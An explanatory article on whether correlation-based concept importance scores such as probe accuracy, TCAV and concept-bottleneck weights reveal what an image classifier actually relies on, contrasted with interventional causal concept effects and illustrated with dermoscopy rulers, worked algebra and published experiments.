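# Do correlation-based concept importance scores show what a classifier actually uses?

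## What does it mean for a classifier to use a concept, and what do the two kinds of score measure?

A concept importance score is a number that estimates how much a trained classifier depends on a property people have a word for, such as stripes, a smile, or a ruler lying beside a mole. Researchers compute these scores because most classifiers of images and text are now neural networks with millions of parameters, and reading those parameters does not show what a network responds to. A hospital therefore needs another way to find out whether its skin-cancer classifier reacts to the mole or to the ruler.

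There are two broad ways to score how important a concept is to a classifier. For a correlational score, the auditor uses labelled examples to look for a statistical link between the concept and the network's internal state or output. For an interventional score, the auditor changes the concept and records how much the output changes. Papers call both scores "importance" or "attribution", although they measure different things and can differ widely for the same network.

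### A classifier, its layers and a ruler

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier, and some of the pictures include a ruler or a printed scale bar. A classifier for such pictures takes in the pixel values and returns a number, called a logit, for each diagnosis, such as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or nevus (an ordinary mole). A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

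The network turns pixels into logits in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers a layer produces for a picture are the picture's activations at that layer, and we can think of them as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The remaining layers compute the logits from that point alone. Below, x is a picture, a(x) is its activations at a chosen layer, h_k is the rest of the network from that layer up to the logit of class k, and f is the whole classifier's output.

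A network need not have any single coordinate that represents "ruler". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty in terms of two vector spaces, the network's, made of pixels and activations, and the human one, made of concepts. An interpretation is then a map from the network's space to ours. The paper represents a concept in the network's space by defining it with examples, so "ruler" is whatever a set of ruler pictures has in common that a set of random pictures lacks. The concept therefore need not be among the labels the network was trained on, but the ruler pictures may share features other than rulers, which would then become part of the definition.

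Concepts can correlate with classes in real data. ISIC 2019 is a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopic images that is often used to test methods of this kind. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, count 260 images annotated as containing a ruler and find a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, presumably because doctors measure the moles that worry them.

### Four claims about the ruler

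Someone who reports that "the ruler matters" to a classifier could mean any of four things.

The weakest is that the ruler is *correlated* with the label, meaning that rulers appear more often in pictures of melanoma than in other pictures. This is a fact about the photographs and would hold even if nobody had trained a classifier on them.

A ruler is *encoded* at a layer if the layer's activations carry information about whether the picture contains one. Later layers may or may not use that information.

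The classifier *uses*, or relies on, the ruler if adding or removing it changes the output while everything else in the picture stays the same. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, using a market-approved classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally laid scale bars from different manufacturers over pictures of 107 harmless moles (nevi) and 23 melanomas, which gave six sets with bars and one without. On the pictures without bars, the classifier had a specificity of 87.9%, meaning that it correctly cleared 94 of the 107 moles. Four of the six bars lowered its specificity on the same moles to between 43.9% and zero, where zero means that it called every harmless mole malignant.

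Last, the ruler may be *spurious*, meaning that it correlates with the label in the data but does not define it. A ruler does not make a mole malignant, so depending on it is a mistake. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) gives a contrasting example, the blue-whitish veil, which dermatologists look for as an indicator of melanoma. A classifier might depend on the veil and the ruler to the same degree and in the same sense, so no measurement on the network would show which dependence is the mistake without knowledge of skin disease.

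Most of the trouble comes from inferring that a classifier uses a concept because one of its layers encodes it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof that this inference is invalid. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, M and Z, and the classifier's output is the sign of Z. Anyone can read M from the layer without error, but setting M to any value leaves the output unchanged. This could easily happen in real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

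Su and Zhang also distinguish between encoded and decodable concepts. A representation encodes M if the mutual information between them exceeds some threshold above zero. M is decodable if some readout from a chosen family, such as all linear models, recovers it with an error below a set tolerance. A concept can be encoded without being decodable. For example, if M is as often negative as positive and the layer keeps only M², the layer preserves the size of M but not its sign, and the best possible guess at M is no better than always guessing the average. So when a readout fails, the signal may be missing, the readout may be too weak, or the sample may be too small.

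Inferring encoding from use is safer than inferring use from encoding. If the picture can affect the output only through a given layer, then adding a ruler cannot change the output without changing that layer's activations, though a linear model may not be able to detect the change. The best argument for measuring encoding is that it can serve as a screen, since a classifier cannot use a concept through a layer that does not encode it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced networks that first predict named concepts and then predict the label from them, treats accurate recovery of concepts as a necessary condition for interpreting an ordinary network after training, but explicitly not a sufficient one.

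### Probe accuracy

All the correlational scores need an auditing dataset. Rane and colleagues use this term for the held-out examples, annotated with the concepts and the outcome, on which an auditor computes a score. Keeping these examples separate from the network's training data matters because rulers and melanoma can be strongly correlated in one dataset and weakly correlated in the other, and the score uses the correlations in the auditing dataset.

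The simplest score is a linear probe's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on. The auditor runs each picture in the auditing dataset through the network, whose parameters stay frozen, and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then trains the probe, a linear model, to predict from those activations whether the picture has a ruler. Rane and colleagues, for instance, fit a logistic regression and average its accuracy over three splits of the data into training and test pictures.

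Plain accuracy would be misleading here. With 260 rulers in 25,331 pictures, a probe that always answers "no ruler" is right 99% of the time. Rane and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For continuous concepts such as age, they use R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts.

A linear probe can show that a layer holds information in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records a common view that a linear probe reveals features the network itself uses, whereas a more complex probe may work out features the network never uses. This seems partly right, because a linear probe can't do much computing of its own, so if it finds the ruler, the network had already made that information accessible. But the procedure never uses the network's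 output. Replacing the weights in every layer above the probed one with random numbers would wreck the classifier and leave the probe's score unchanged.

### The concept activation vector and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues wanted a score that does involve the output. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts out like a probe.

1. Collect pictures that have the concept and a set of random pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures from an image search were enough.
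2. Record the activations of both sets at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them.
3. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV, written v and scaled to length 1.
4. For each picture x of class k, compute how fast the logit of k rises if the activations move a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v, where ∇h_k is the gradient, the list of the logit's rates of change with respect to each activation.
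5. Report the share of the class's pictures for which that rate is positive.

As a formula:

TCAV score = (number of class-k pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k pictures)

If moving towards "ruler" raises the melanoma logit for 150 of 200 melanoma pictures, the score is 0.75. In Kim and colleagues' main example, the class is "zebra" and the concept is "striped". As expected, stripes came out as important in two widely used image networks.

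Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets, so the method needs a check against noise. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, and drop concepts that fail. In their zebra example, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" at one layer. The test guards against meaningless directions, but it can't catch a direction that consistently combines rulers with the kind of mole that people measure, because that mixture recurs in every run.

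*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) interprets TCAV scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence. Because 0.5 means no influence, some researchers rescale the score by its distance from 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues also point out that the score counts how often the influence is positive and ignores how large it is. A network whose melanoma logit rises very slightly along the ruler direction for every melanoma picture scores 1.0, while one whose logit rises steeply for 60% of the pictures and falls slightly for the rest scores 0.6. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how much a classifier relies on a concept, rather than whether it does. When a concept has hardly any influence, even the sign is close to random, and using more examples does not make it reliable.

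Researchers disagree about what kind of score TCAV is. Kim and colleagues class it as a perturbation method, because it changes the activations slightly and measures how the output changes. Schnoor and colleagues hold that the accuracy of the CAV shows whether a concept is encoded, and that the sensitivity S(x) shows whether the network uses it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call TCAV a correlation-based method. TCAV is a hybrid. Its gradient comes from the model and describes how the logit responds to a small move along the direction v, but v and its label, "ruler", come from correlations in the examples. A positive S(x) establishes that the output is sensitive to something along v. Whether that something is the ruler depends on how cleanly the two sets of pictures isolated rulers. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues,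 2026) makes the related criticism that changing the example pictures shifts the concept vector, although the model's output stays the same for every input. Since co-occurrence in the examples is what links the concept's name to a direction in the network, TCAV belongs with the correlational scores, though it is the only one of them that includes a measurement of the model's behaviour.

### The weights of a surrogate

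The remaining correlational score comes from building a second, simpler model out of concepts and reading its weights. The usual vehicle is the post-hoc concept bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They begin with a concept bank, one CAV for each concept, which they learn from 50 pairs of images per concept. Where labelled images are scarce, they take the vectors from the text side of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space. Then they project each picture's activations onto every concept vector c_i,

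(a(x) · c_i) / ‖c_i‖²

which gives one number per concept, roughly "how much ruler" and "how much veil". Finally they train a sparse linear model to classify pictures from these numbers alone. "Sparse" means that a penalty pushes most weights towards zero, so that a person can read the ones that are left. On a skin-lesion dataset with eight concepts, the largest weights for malignancy fell on blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which agrees with medical knowledge.

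Strictly, those weights describe the new model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train it to predict the true labels, and their training objective does not include the original classifier's output. That is fine if the aim is to replace the classifier with a more readable one, as theirs largely was. Auditors use the bottleneck differently. Tokas and colleagues describe it as a surrogate trained to mimic a black box's predictions, with its final weights taken as the concept attributions. The black box then supplies the training target, but if the auditor cannot see inside it, the concept numbers have to come from some other network, and the surrogate and the black box share only their outputs. A large weight on "ruler" shows that the ruler number helps to predict what the black box will output. This could be because the black box responds to rulers, or because it responds to ugly moles and ugly moles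 have rulers next to them.

Similar performance does not show that a bottleneck uses the same concepts as the original network. On the skin-lesion data, the bottleneck came close to the original network, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.947 against 0.963 (1 is perfect ranking). However, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that bottlenecks built from random directions, which represent no concept, can also reach competitive accuracy.

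### The causal concept effect

Interventional scores start from the definition of use and try to measure it directly. Goyal and colleagues give the standard formula. They picture the world as a chain: concepts such as the mole's shape, the lighting and the ruler together produce an image, and the image produces the classifier's output. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

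E[f | do(C=1)] − E[f | do(C=0)]

E stands for an average over pictures. The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and means intervening in the process that made the picture to set the value of C. Under do(ruler = present), every picture has a ruler, whether or not the doctor would have used one, while the mole, the lighting and the camera stay as they were. Under do(ruler = absent), no picture has a ruler. The effect is the average difference between the classifier's outputs under the two interventions.

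It is easy to confuse this with the observed difference,

E[f | C=1] − E[f | C=0]

which compares the pictures that happen to have rulers with the pictures that happen not to. Those are different pictures of different moles. An invented example shows how much that can matter. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show irregular moles and 800 show regular ones, with rulers distributed as follows.

| | With ruler | Without ruler |
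|---|---|---|
| Irregular moles | 100 | 100 |
| Regular moles | 80 | 720 |

Suppose the classifier gives every irregular mole a melanoma probability of 0.9 and every regular mole 0.1, and ignores rulers. Its output averages 0.54 on the 180 pictures with a ruler and 0.20 on the 820 without one. The observed difference is about 0.35, which looks like a heavy dependence on rulers. The causal concept effect is zero, because the average output is 0.26 whether all the pictures have rulers or none do.

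If the classifier relies slightly on the ruler, adding 0.05 to its output whenever one is present, the causal effect becomes 0.05 and the observed difference rises to about 0.40. The remaining 0.35 or so comes from confounding and is seven times the causal effect, but nobody could work out this split from the 0.40 alone. This is the simplest case of partial reliance, where a concept affects the output without fully determining it.

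The scale-bar experiment fits the causal formula almost exactly, because Winkler and colleagues added the bars to the pictures themselves. The classifier called 12% of the 107 nevi malignant without a bar and between 56% and 100% with one of the four harmful bars, a causal effect of 44 to 88 percentage points. They report no such increase for the other two bars, so "scale bar" is a less precise concept than the formula implies, and adding different bars amounts to different interventions. Goyal and colleagues define the expectation over a particular process for generating images, and the effect can change when the process does.

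The definition also assumes that one can set a concept while leaving all the rest alone, which Goyal and colleagues admit might fail when concepts exclude each other. Making the change can also be hard. Pasting in a scale bar is simple, but to measure the effect of "male" on a classifier of doctors, one would ideally replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. Any method that only approximates this edit introduces its own errors.

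Averaging can also hide a classifier's use of a concept. Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" when a picture has a ruler or a dark border but not both, and half the pictures have dark borders. Switching the ruler from absent to present changes every output. But half the outputs are "melanoma" without the ruler and half are with it, so the causal concept effect is zero. Su and Zhang's definition of use, which compares the whole distribution of outputs under the two settings, would also miss this dependence. The example is contrived, but a milder version is plausible. If a ruler raised the score of small moles and lowered that of large ones, its effects would partly cancel out. The fix is to compare each picture with its own edited copy and look at the individual differences before averaging.

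## How can a score be high for a concept the model ignores?

An auditor can also make the opposite error and report an appreciable score for a concept the classifier does not rely on. This can happen with only two concepts and two activations, a case small enough that we can calculate exactly where the error comes from.

### Two concepts, two activations

Suppose two concepts, A and B, such as an irregular mole and a ruler, are each present (+1) in half the pictures and absent (−1) in the other half. If their correlation is r, then A averages r over the pictures with B and −r over the pictures without it. At r = 0.6, 80% of the pictures with a ruler also show an irregular mole, compared with 55% at r = 0.1.

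Suppose a layer has two activations,

h₁ = A + noise

h₂ = B + noise

where the noise terms are independent and each has variance σ². Suppose also that the melanoma logit is simply h₁. Adding a ruler to a picture changes h₂, but the logit does not depend on h₂, so the causal concept effect of B is zero. The layer still encodes B, and a linear probe would find it there.

Now work out the TCAV score for B. The simplest way to get a CAV is the difference of means: take the average activations of the pictures with B and subtract the average activations of the pictures without it. The first activation averages r with B and −r without it, and the second averages 1 and −1. The difference is (2r, 2), so the CAV points along (r, 1). Scaled to length 1, it is

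v = (r, 1) / √(1 + r²)

The gradient of the logit is (1, 0) for every picture, because the logit rises one for one with h₁ and not at all with h₂. The directional derivative is therefore

S = (1, 0) · v = r / √(1 + r²)

which comes to 0.10 at r = 0.1 and 0.51 at r = 0.6. It is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.0 in both cases. That is the highest possible score, for a concept with no effect at all.

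The gradient correctly has a zero for B, so the error comes from v. The example pictures with B contained more A than the pictures without it, so the direction labelled "ruler" is partly a direction for irregular moles.

The logit in this example is linear in the activations, which makes the score extreme but does not cause the false positive. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that when no non-linear step follows a layer, every picture has the same gradient, so a single CAV can only score exactly 0 or 1. They leave such layers out of their tests for that reason. If the logit is instead any smooth function g(h₁), with slope g′ at a given picture, the derivative along B's CAV is g′ · r/√(1 + r²). A's CAV points along (1, r), and the derivative along it is g′/√(1 + r²). As long as r is positive, these two derivatives have the same sign for every picture.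 If A's TCAV score is 0.8, B's is also 0.8, whether r is 0.01 or 0.6.

### What counting signs hides

The derivatives do differ in size, since B's is r times A's. At r = 0.1, an auditor who averaged each concept's derivatives would get 0.10 for B and nearly 1 for A, and would probably conclude that B hardly matters. TCAV discards the sizes, although Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take them into account.

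Using the sizes of the derivatives would help when the correlation is weak, but at r = 0.6 the average derivatives are 0.51 for B and 0.86 for A, so B would look moderately important. Sizes also cannot distinguish contamination from partial reliance. Suppose the logit is h₁ + c·h₂, where c is the model's real weight on B. The derivative along B's CAV is then (r + c)/√(1 + r²), while changing B from absent to present moves the logit by 2c.

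| Correlation in the examples (r) | Real weight on B (c) | Effect of adding B on the logit | Derivative along B's CAV | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.8 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

So a model that ignores B and a model that gives it 40% of A's weight can have almost the same derivative if A and B were correlated differently in the examples the auditors used for each. In the last row, B counts as evidence against melanoma in the model but still gets the top score for positive influence.

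### Fitting the direction instead of averaging

Kim and colleagues' method trains a classifier to find the CAV, which gives a different direction from the difference of means. Linear regression is the easiest version to calculate. If we predict B from h₁ and h₂, the ratio of the weight on h₁ to the weight on h₂ is

rσ² / (1 − r² + σ²)

At r = 0.6, the regression gives 0.08 when σ² = 0.1 and 0.37 when σ² = 1. The difference of means would give 0.6 in both cases, so the regression removes much of the contamination when the noise is low.

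The weight on A shrinks as h₂ becomes less noisy, because h₂ alone then nearly determines whether B is present. When h₂ is noisy, knowing that the mole is irregular helps to guess whether there is a ruler, so a good predictor of B puts weight on A. This weight improves prediction, but it is wrong for a CAV, which is meant to isolate B. Even when the weight is small, it stays positive whenever r is positive and h₂ has any noise, so the TCAV score is still 1.0.

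Auditors with few examples and many activations sometimes add a penalty that keeps the weights small. In this example, a ridge penalty of strength λ has the same effect as extra noise, replacing σ² with σ² + λ in the formula. At r = 0.6 and σ² = 0.1, a penalty of 1 raises the ratio from 0.08 to 0.38. As the penalty grows, the ratio approaches r, the value that the difference of means gives. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive this convergence to the difference of means for activations in general, given equal numbers of concept and non-concept examples.

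### Why the significance test does not help

Kim and colleagues test the scores from repeated runs against 0.5, while Nicolson and colleagues compare them with the scores of CAVs trained to separate two random sets of pictures.

In the two-activation example, two random sets differ only by chance, so the first component of a random CAV is positive as often as negative. Its TCAV score is therefore 1 half the time and 0 the other half, with a mean of 0.5. With r = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and a fresh draw of 30 pictures with B and 30 without for each run, the first component of the CAV for B is positive in about 77% of runs. Over 500 runs its mean score is then about 0.77, far enough from 0.5 for B to pass the significance test. More pictures make this error more consistent, raising the share of positive runs to 91% with 100 of each kind and 99.9% with 500.

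B can also look significant when A and B are uncorrelated in the world. The usual procedure keeps the same concept examples in every run and changes only the random pictures. Suppose 18 of the auditor's 30 ruler pictures happen to show irregular moles, when an even split would be 15. Chance alone produces at least that many in 18% of such sets. If each run uses 30 random pictures for comparison, the first component will be positive in about 85% of the retrainings, and B will again look significant. Every run uses the same unbalanced ruler pictures, so agreement between runs is not evidence against a chance result.

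### Contaminated examples

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much this happens with real pictures by building CAVs that were wrong on purpose. They used ResNet-50, a common image network, and 148 kinds of object from Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled objects and textures. For each object, such as "horse", they did the following.

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
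2. Run the probe over further pictures without horses, and keep those that it wrongly classifies as horses until there are 50.
3. Train a second probe with these 50 horseless pictures as its "horse" examples.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out pictures, half of which really contain horses.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

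The accuracy result shows that a probe can classify horses quite well without any horses among its positive examples, so high accuracy does not establish that a CAV represents the horse. The similarity between the two probes is weaker evidence, because the ordinary probe selected the second one's pictures and some of the resemblance comes from that selection. Also, a picture that the ordinary probe mistakes for a horse might show a cow, which shares real features with a horse, rather than just a meadow.

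In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the influence of the background more directly by cutting the objects out of the test pictures and putting them on random backgrounds. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of difference-of-means CAVs from 80% to 54%. The unnatural look of cut-out objects may account for part of the drop, but probably not most of it, because probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63% to 59%. Visualisations also suggested a reliance on background. The "car" direction responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" direction often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

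More examples helped the trained probes but not the difference of means, as the algebra suggests. If a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive pictures, the one exception barely changes the average, but a trained probe can shift its boundary to fit it.

A contaminated CAV can still rank a strongly related class above unrelated ones. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across the network's 1,000 classes, moving along the dog direction raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. The scores are more likely to mislead when the question is whether the network uses the concept itself or something that usually appears with it.

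The pictures *without* the concept matter just as much, since a difference of means subtracts one average from the other. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) call the usual choice of non-concept examples rather arbitrary, and they illustrate the danger with an attack that works directly on the activations of a small image network. They manipulated the CAV so that the sensitivities of chosen classes moved towards a chosen sign, which pushes the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. The attack is a worst case, so it doesn't measure how far ordinary choices go wrong.

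Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem in practice with a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019 to detect melanoma. They built CAVs from 70 pictures per concept. With random pictures as the negative set, the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, but the CAVs for opposite concepts were then most similar to each other. For instance, the CAV for regular blood vessels had zero or negative similarity to every other concept except irregular blood vessels. This is probably because the two concepts shared a negative set, so both CAVs partly pointed away from those pictures.

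In the TCAV scores from these CAVs, atypical and irregular features scored high for malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless decline to interpret the scores, because the CAVs do not seem to represent the concepts they were named after. That decision seems right, and the result is a problem for anyone who judges a concept score by whether it makes medical sense.

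As a more useful check, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV and looking at the extremes. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, pinstripes ranked highest. They also propose replacing the random negative set with examples of rival concepts, such as dots and meshes for "striped". In the algebra, the contamination disappears when the concept set and the negative set contain equal amounts of A, which makes r zero in the examples. An auditor can balance the sets this way only for an A they have thought of.

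### A correlated auditing dataset

Better selection can fix a chance correlation in a set of 30 pictures, but a correlation that runs through the whole auditing dataset is harder to fix. If doctors everywhere photograph suspicious moles with a ruler beside them, a larger sample only reproduces the correlation more exactly. Such a correlation also affects scores that don't use a CAV, such as the weights of a surrogate model. An obvious remedy is to control statistically for the other concepts, but this requires labels for them.

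Schnoor and colleagues, in the α-TCAV paper, illustrate this with CUB, a collection of labelled bird photographs. Some attributes are common in one species and rare in another, so a direction for the attribute may partly be a direction for the species. The researchers computed each attribute's direction in two ways. One took the difference between all pictures with the attribute and all those without. The other took that difference within each species and then averaged over species. For many combinations of attribute and class, the share of pictures with a positive derivative differed considerably between the two, although the network was the same and only the weighting of the examples had changed. Schnoor and colleagues say that even the species-balanced direction is not a causal standard, since other features could still vary with the attribute within a species.

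### Entangled representations

So far we have assumed that each concept has its own activation. Concepts can also share activations within a layer, and this overlap can give a high score to a concept the model ignores, even when the examples are perfectly balanced.

In a modified example, r = 0, the first activation is A − 0.6B + noise, the second is still B + noise, and the logit is h₁ + 0.6h₂. The two contributions from B cancel, so the model still ignores it. The difference of means for B points along (−0.6, 1) and the gradient is (1, 0.6), so their dot product is correctly zero. But with σ² = 0.1, the regression direction points along (−0.06, 1.1). The derivative along it is 0.54, so the TCAV score is 1.0.

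The regression is fitted to *detect* B, and h₂ is nearly enough to do that alone. A step along the regression's direction therefore raises h₂ and leaves h₁ nearly unchanged. Adding a real ruler would change both, and their effects on the logit would cancel. The derivative correctly describes how the logit responds to the step, but adding a ruler doesn't produce that step. Of the two common ways to find a CAV, the difference of means keeps any correlation in the examples, while a trained classifier can give a misleading direction on a layer with overlapping concepts even if the examples contain no such correlation.

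Nicolson and colleagues say, roughly, that a CAV for one concept is entangled with another concept if pictures of the other concept also score higher along it. To study this, they built Elements, a set of generated pictures that each contain four shapes with various colours and textures. They trained networks on three versions of the set. In the first, colours, shapes and textures occurred in every combination. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be blue or green. In the third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red.

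The scores were for the class "striped triangles", whose label depends on stripes and triangles but not on colour. With the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. With the second version, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, because it recognised all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles in the 5,000-picture test set. They conclude that the overlap between the red and triangle CAVs made the red score misleadingly high.

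That is probably the main explanation, but the experiment isn't decisive, for two reasons. First, perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't require red, but it could still rely on red partially. In the second version every red shape is a triangle, so a network could let redness raise the logit and still make no mistakes. Testing the network on a red square would settle this, as would using a network that never had the chance to learn the concept. Second, the example pictures followed the same restrictions as the training pictures, so every "red" example consisted of red triangles. These correlated examples could have produced the high score without any overlap in the network's own representation.

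They suggest comparing the CAVs with each other. In the second version, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had a small positive similarity, and in the third they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. In the original two-activation example, the cosine between the difference-of-means CAVs for A and B is 2r/(1 + r²), so it also rises, from 0.20 at r = 0.1 to 0.88 at r = 0.6. A high similarity is a good warning that a score may be false, but a low one is less reassuring, since the false TCAV score was already 1.0 at r = 0.1.

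### Scores that change from run to run

The last source of error is sampling noise. Each CAV depends on which pictures the auditor sampled, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a TCAV score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and so does the variance of the derivative for any one picture. Their experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text agree with this.

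In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew, leaving the score unstable. They attribute this mainly to borderline pictures, where the derivative is zero or close to it. Even when the CAV is very accurate, a tiny error in it decides the sign for those pictures. The errors don't average out across a class, because all its pictures share one CAV and their signs can flip together. In the two-activation example with r = 0, every picture is borderline, so the score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run no matter how large the sample is. An auditor who ran the method once would have an even chance of reporting the maximum score for an ignored concept.

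Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance by s. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random pictures each. For a stable direction, they recommend the difference of means with as many pictures as possible, which is also much faster to compute. But this advice only secures stability, and the difference of means is also the estimator that retains correlated features. Their variance covers only the choice of random pictures and treats the concept examples as fixed, so it would not reflect the accident that 18 of the 30 ruler pictures show irregular moles.

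TCAV scores also vary with the choice of layer, and resampling does not remove this variation. Nicolson and colleagues compared scores across layers and found that for 23% of the concept–class pairs in Elements, and 14% of those they tried on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction of influence from the rest. In their melanoma network, the TCAV score for rulers was above the random baseline at one late layer and below it at another, although the two CAVs were almost equally accurate. They draw no conclusion about whether the network used rulers.

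Schnoor and colleagues designed α-TCAV to handle the borderline pictures. It replaces each picture's yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the derivative and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. A derivative near zero then counts as about half a vote. A very large α gives ordinary TCAV, and a very small one makes every vote about ½.

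They derive two settings for α, assuming that the derivative for a given picture varies normally from one draw of examples to another.

- One setting gives the same expected score as averaging over several runs, but it needs only one CAV, trained on all the examples. Its variance is never larger under the model, and it is about a third lower for a neutral concept.
- The other divides each picture's derivative by its standard deviation across draws. The result is the probability, given the data, that the true derivative is positive.

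This conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to split the pictures between runs, and Schnoor and colleagues have the stronger argument where their assumptions hold. But the proof uses the true variability of the CAV, which an auditor has to estimate. The probability version also remains noisy for a truly neutral concept. Its value for a single picture is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which is better than being either 0 or 1 with equal probability, but it will not reliably be near ½.

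The smooth score also fails to measure how much the concept matters, because it depends on the size of the derivative relative to the noise. A tiny influence still scores close to 1 if the auditor has measured it precisely. For the model that ignores B, with r = 0.1 and 500 pictures of each kind, the probability version would typically be about 0.999. That score correctly shows that the derivative along the direction (r, 1) is positive, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses the ruler.

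Schnoor and colleagues write that smoothing "cannot remove semantic or species-composition confounding from the target direction". On the bird photographs, smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. As they increased the number of examples from 40 to 400, the variance of every score fell, but the error of some smoothed scores, measured against the species-balanced direction, rose modestly. This happened because the systematic difference between the two directions became easier to see with less noise.

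## Do the scores stay low for a concept the model never learned?

The two-activation example shows that false positives are possible, but a real network differs from it in many ways. Scores are hard to check on a real network because nobody knows in advance which concepts it uses. Experimenters therefore plant a cue, such as a tag in the corner of a picture. If they keep the cue out of every training picture, the network cannot learn to associate it with a class, so any appreciable importance the cue gets in an audit is a false positive.

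The strictest test of an importance score is a concept the model never learned, because the correct score is zero. For a concept the model did learn, we know only that the score should be above zero, so a score several times too high could go unnoticed.

A network can still respond to a cue it never saw in training. A pasted tag covers whatever was beneath it, and its letters may trigger features that the network learned for other shapes. Keeping the cue out of training rules out a learned association, but not every effect on the output. The safest designs therefore also add the cue to some pictures and check whether the output changes.

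### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, and tell ten dog breeds apart. They trained some networks on ordinary pictures and others on pictures with a cue added to a single class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto the pictures of children in the pre-puberty stage.

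To verify what each network relied on, they took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network had put in another class, added the cue, and measured how often the network switched to the class that the cue had accompanied in training. They called a network spurious if this "spurious score" was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

This interventional measurement closes the gap described above fairly well, but it is coarse. It counts only changes in the winning class, so it would miss a tag that raised the pre-puberty probability from 10% to 40% without changing the diagnosis. The thresholds also exclude every network that scored between 0.1 and 0.85, where many cases of partial reliance would fall, so the study compares near-total reliance with almost none.

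Adebayo and colleagues tested the concept score TCAV. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones, and the wrist. The researchers used 325 annotated pictures per concept and trained each CAV 100 times. They then made three comparisons with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution.

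- **Known cue.** Does the method point to the cue when the network relies on it and the auditor tests for it?
- **Cause for concern.** Do the scores for the ordinary concepts differ between a spurious network and a normal one? An auditor who has never thought of the tag can only look at these.
- **False alarm.** Does the method point to the cue when the network is normal?

When the auditor tested for the cue by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes. It struggled with the blur even then.

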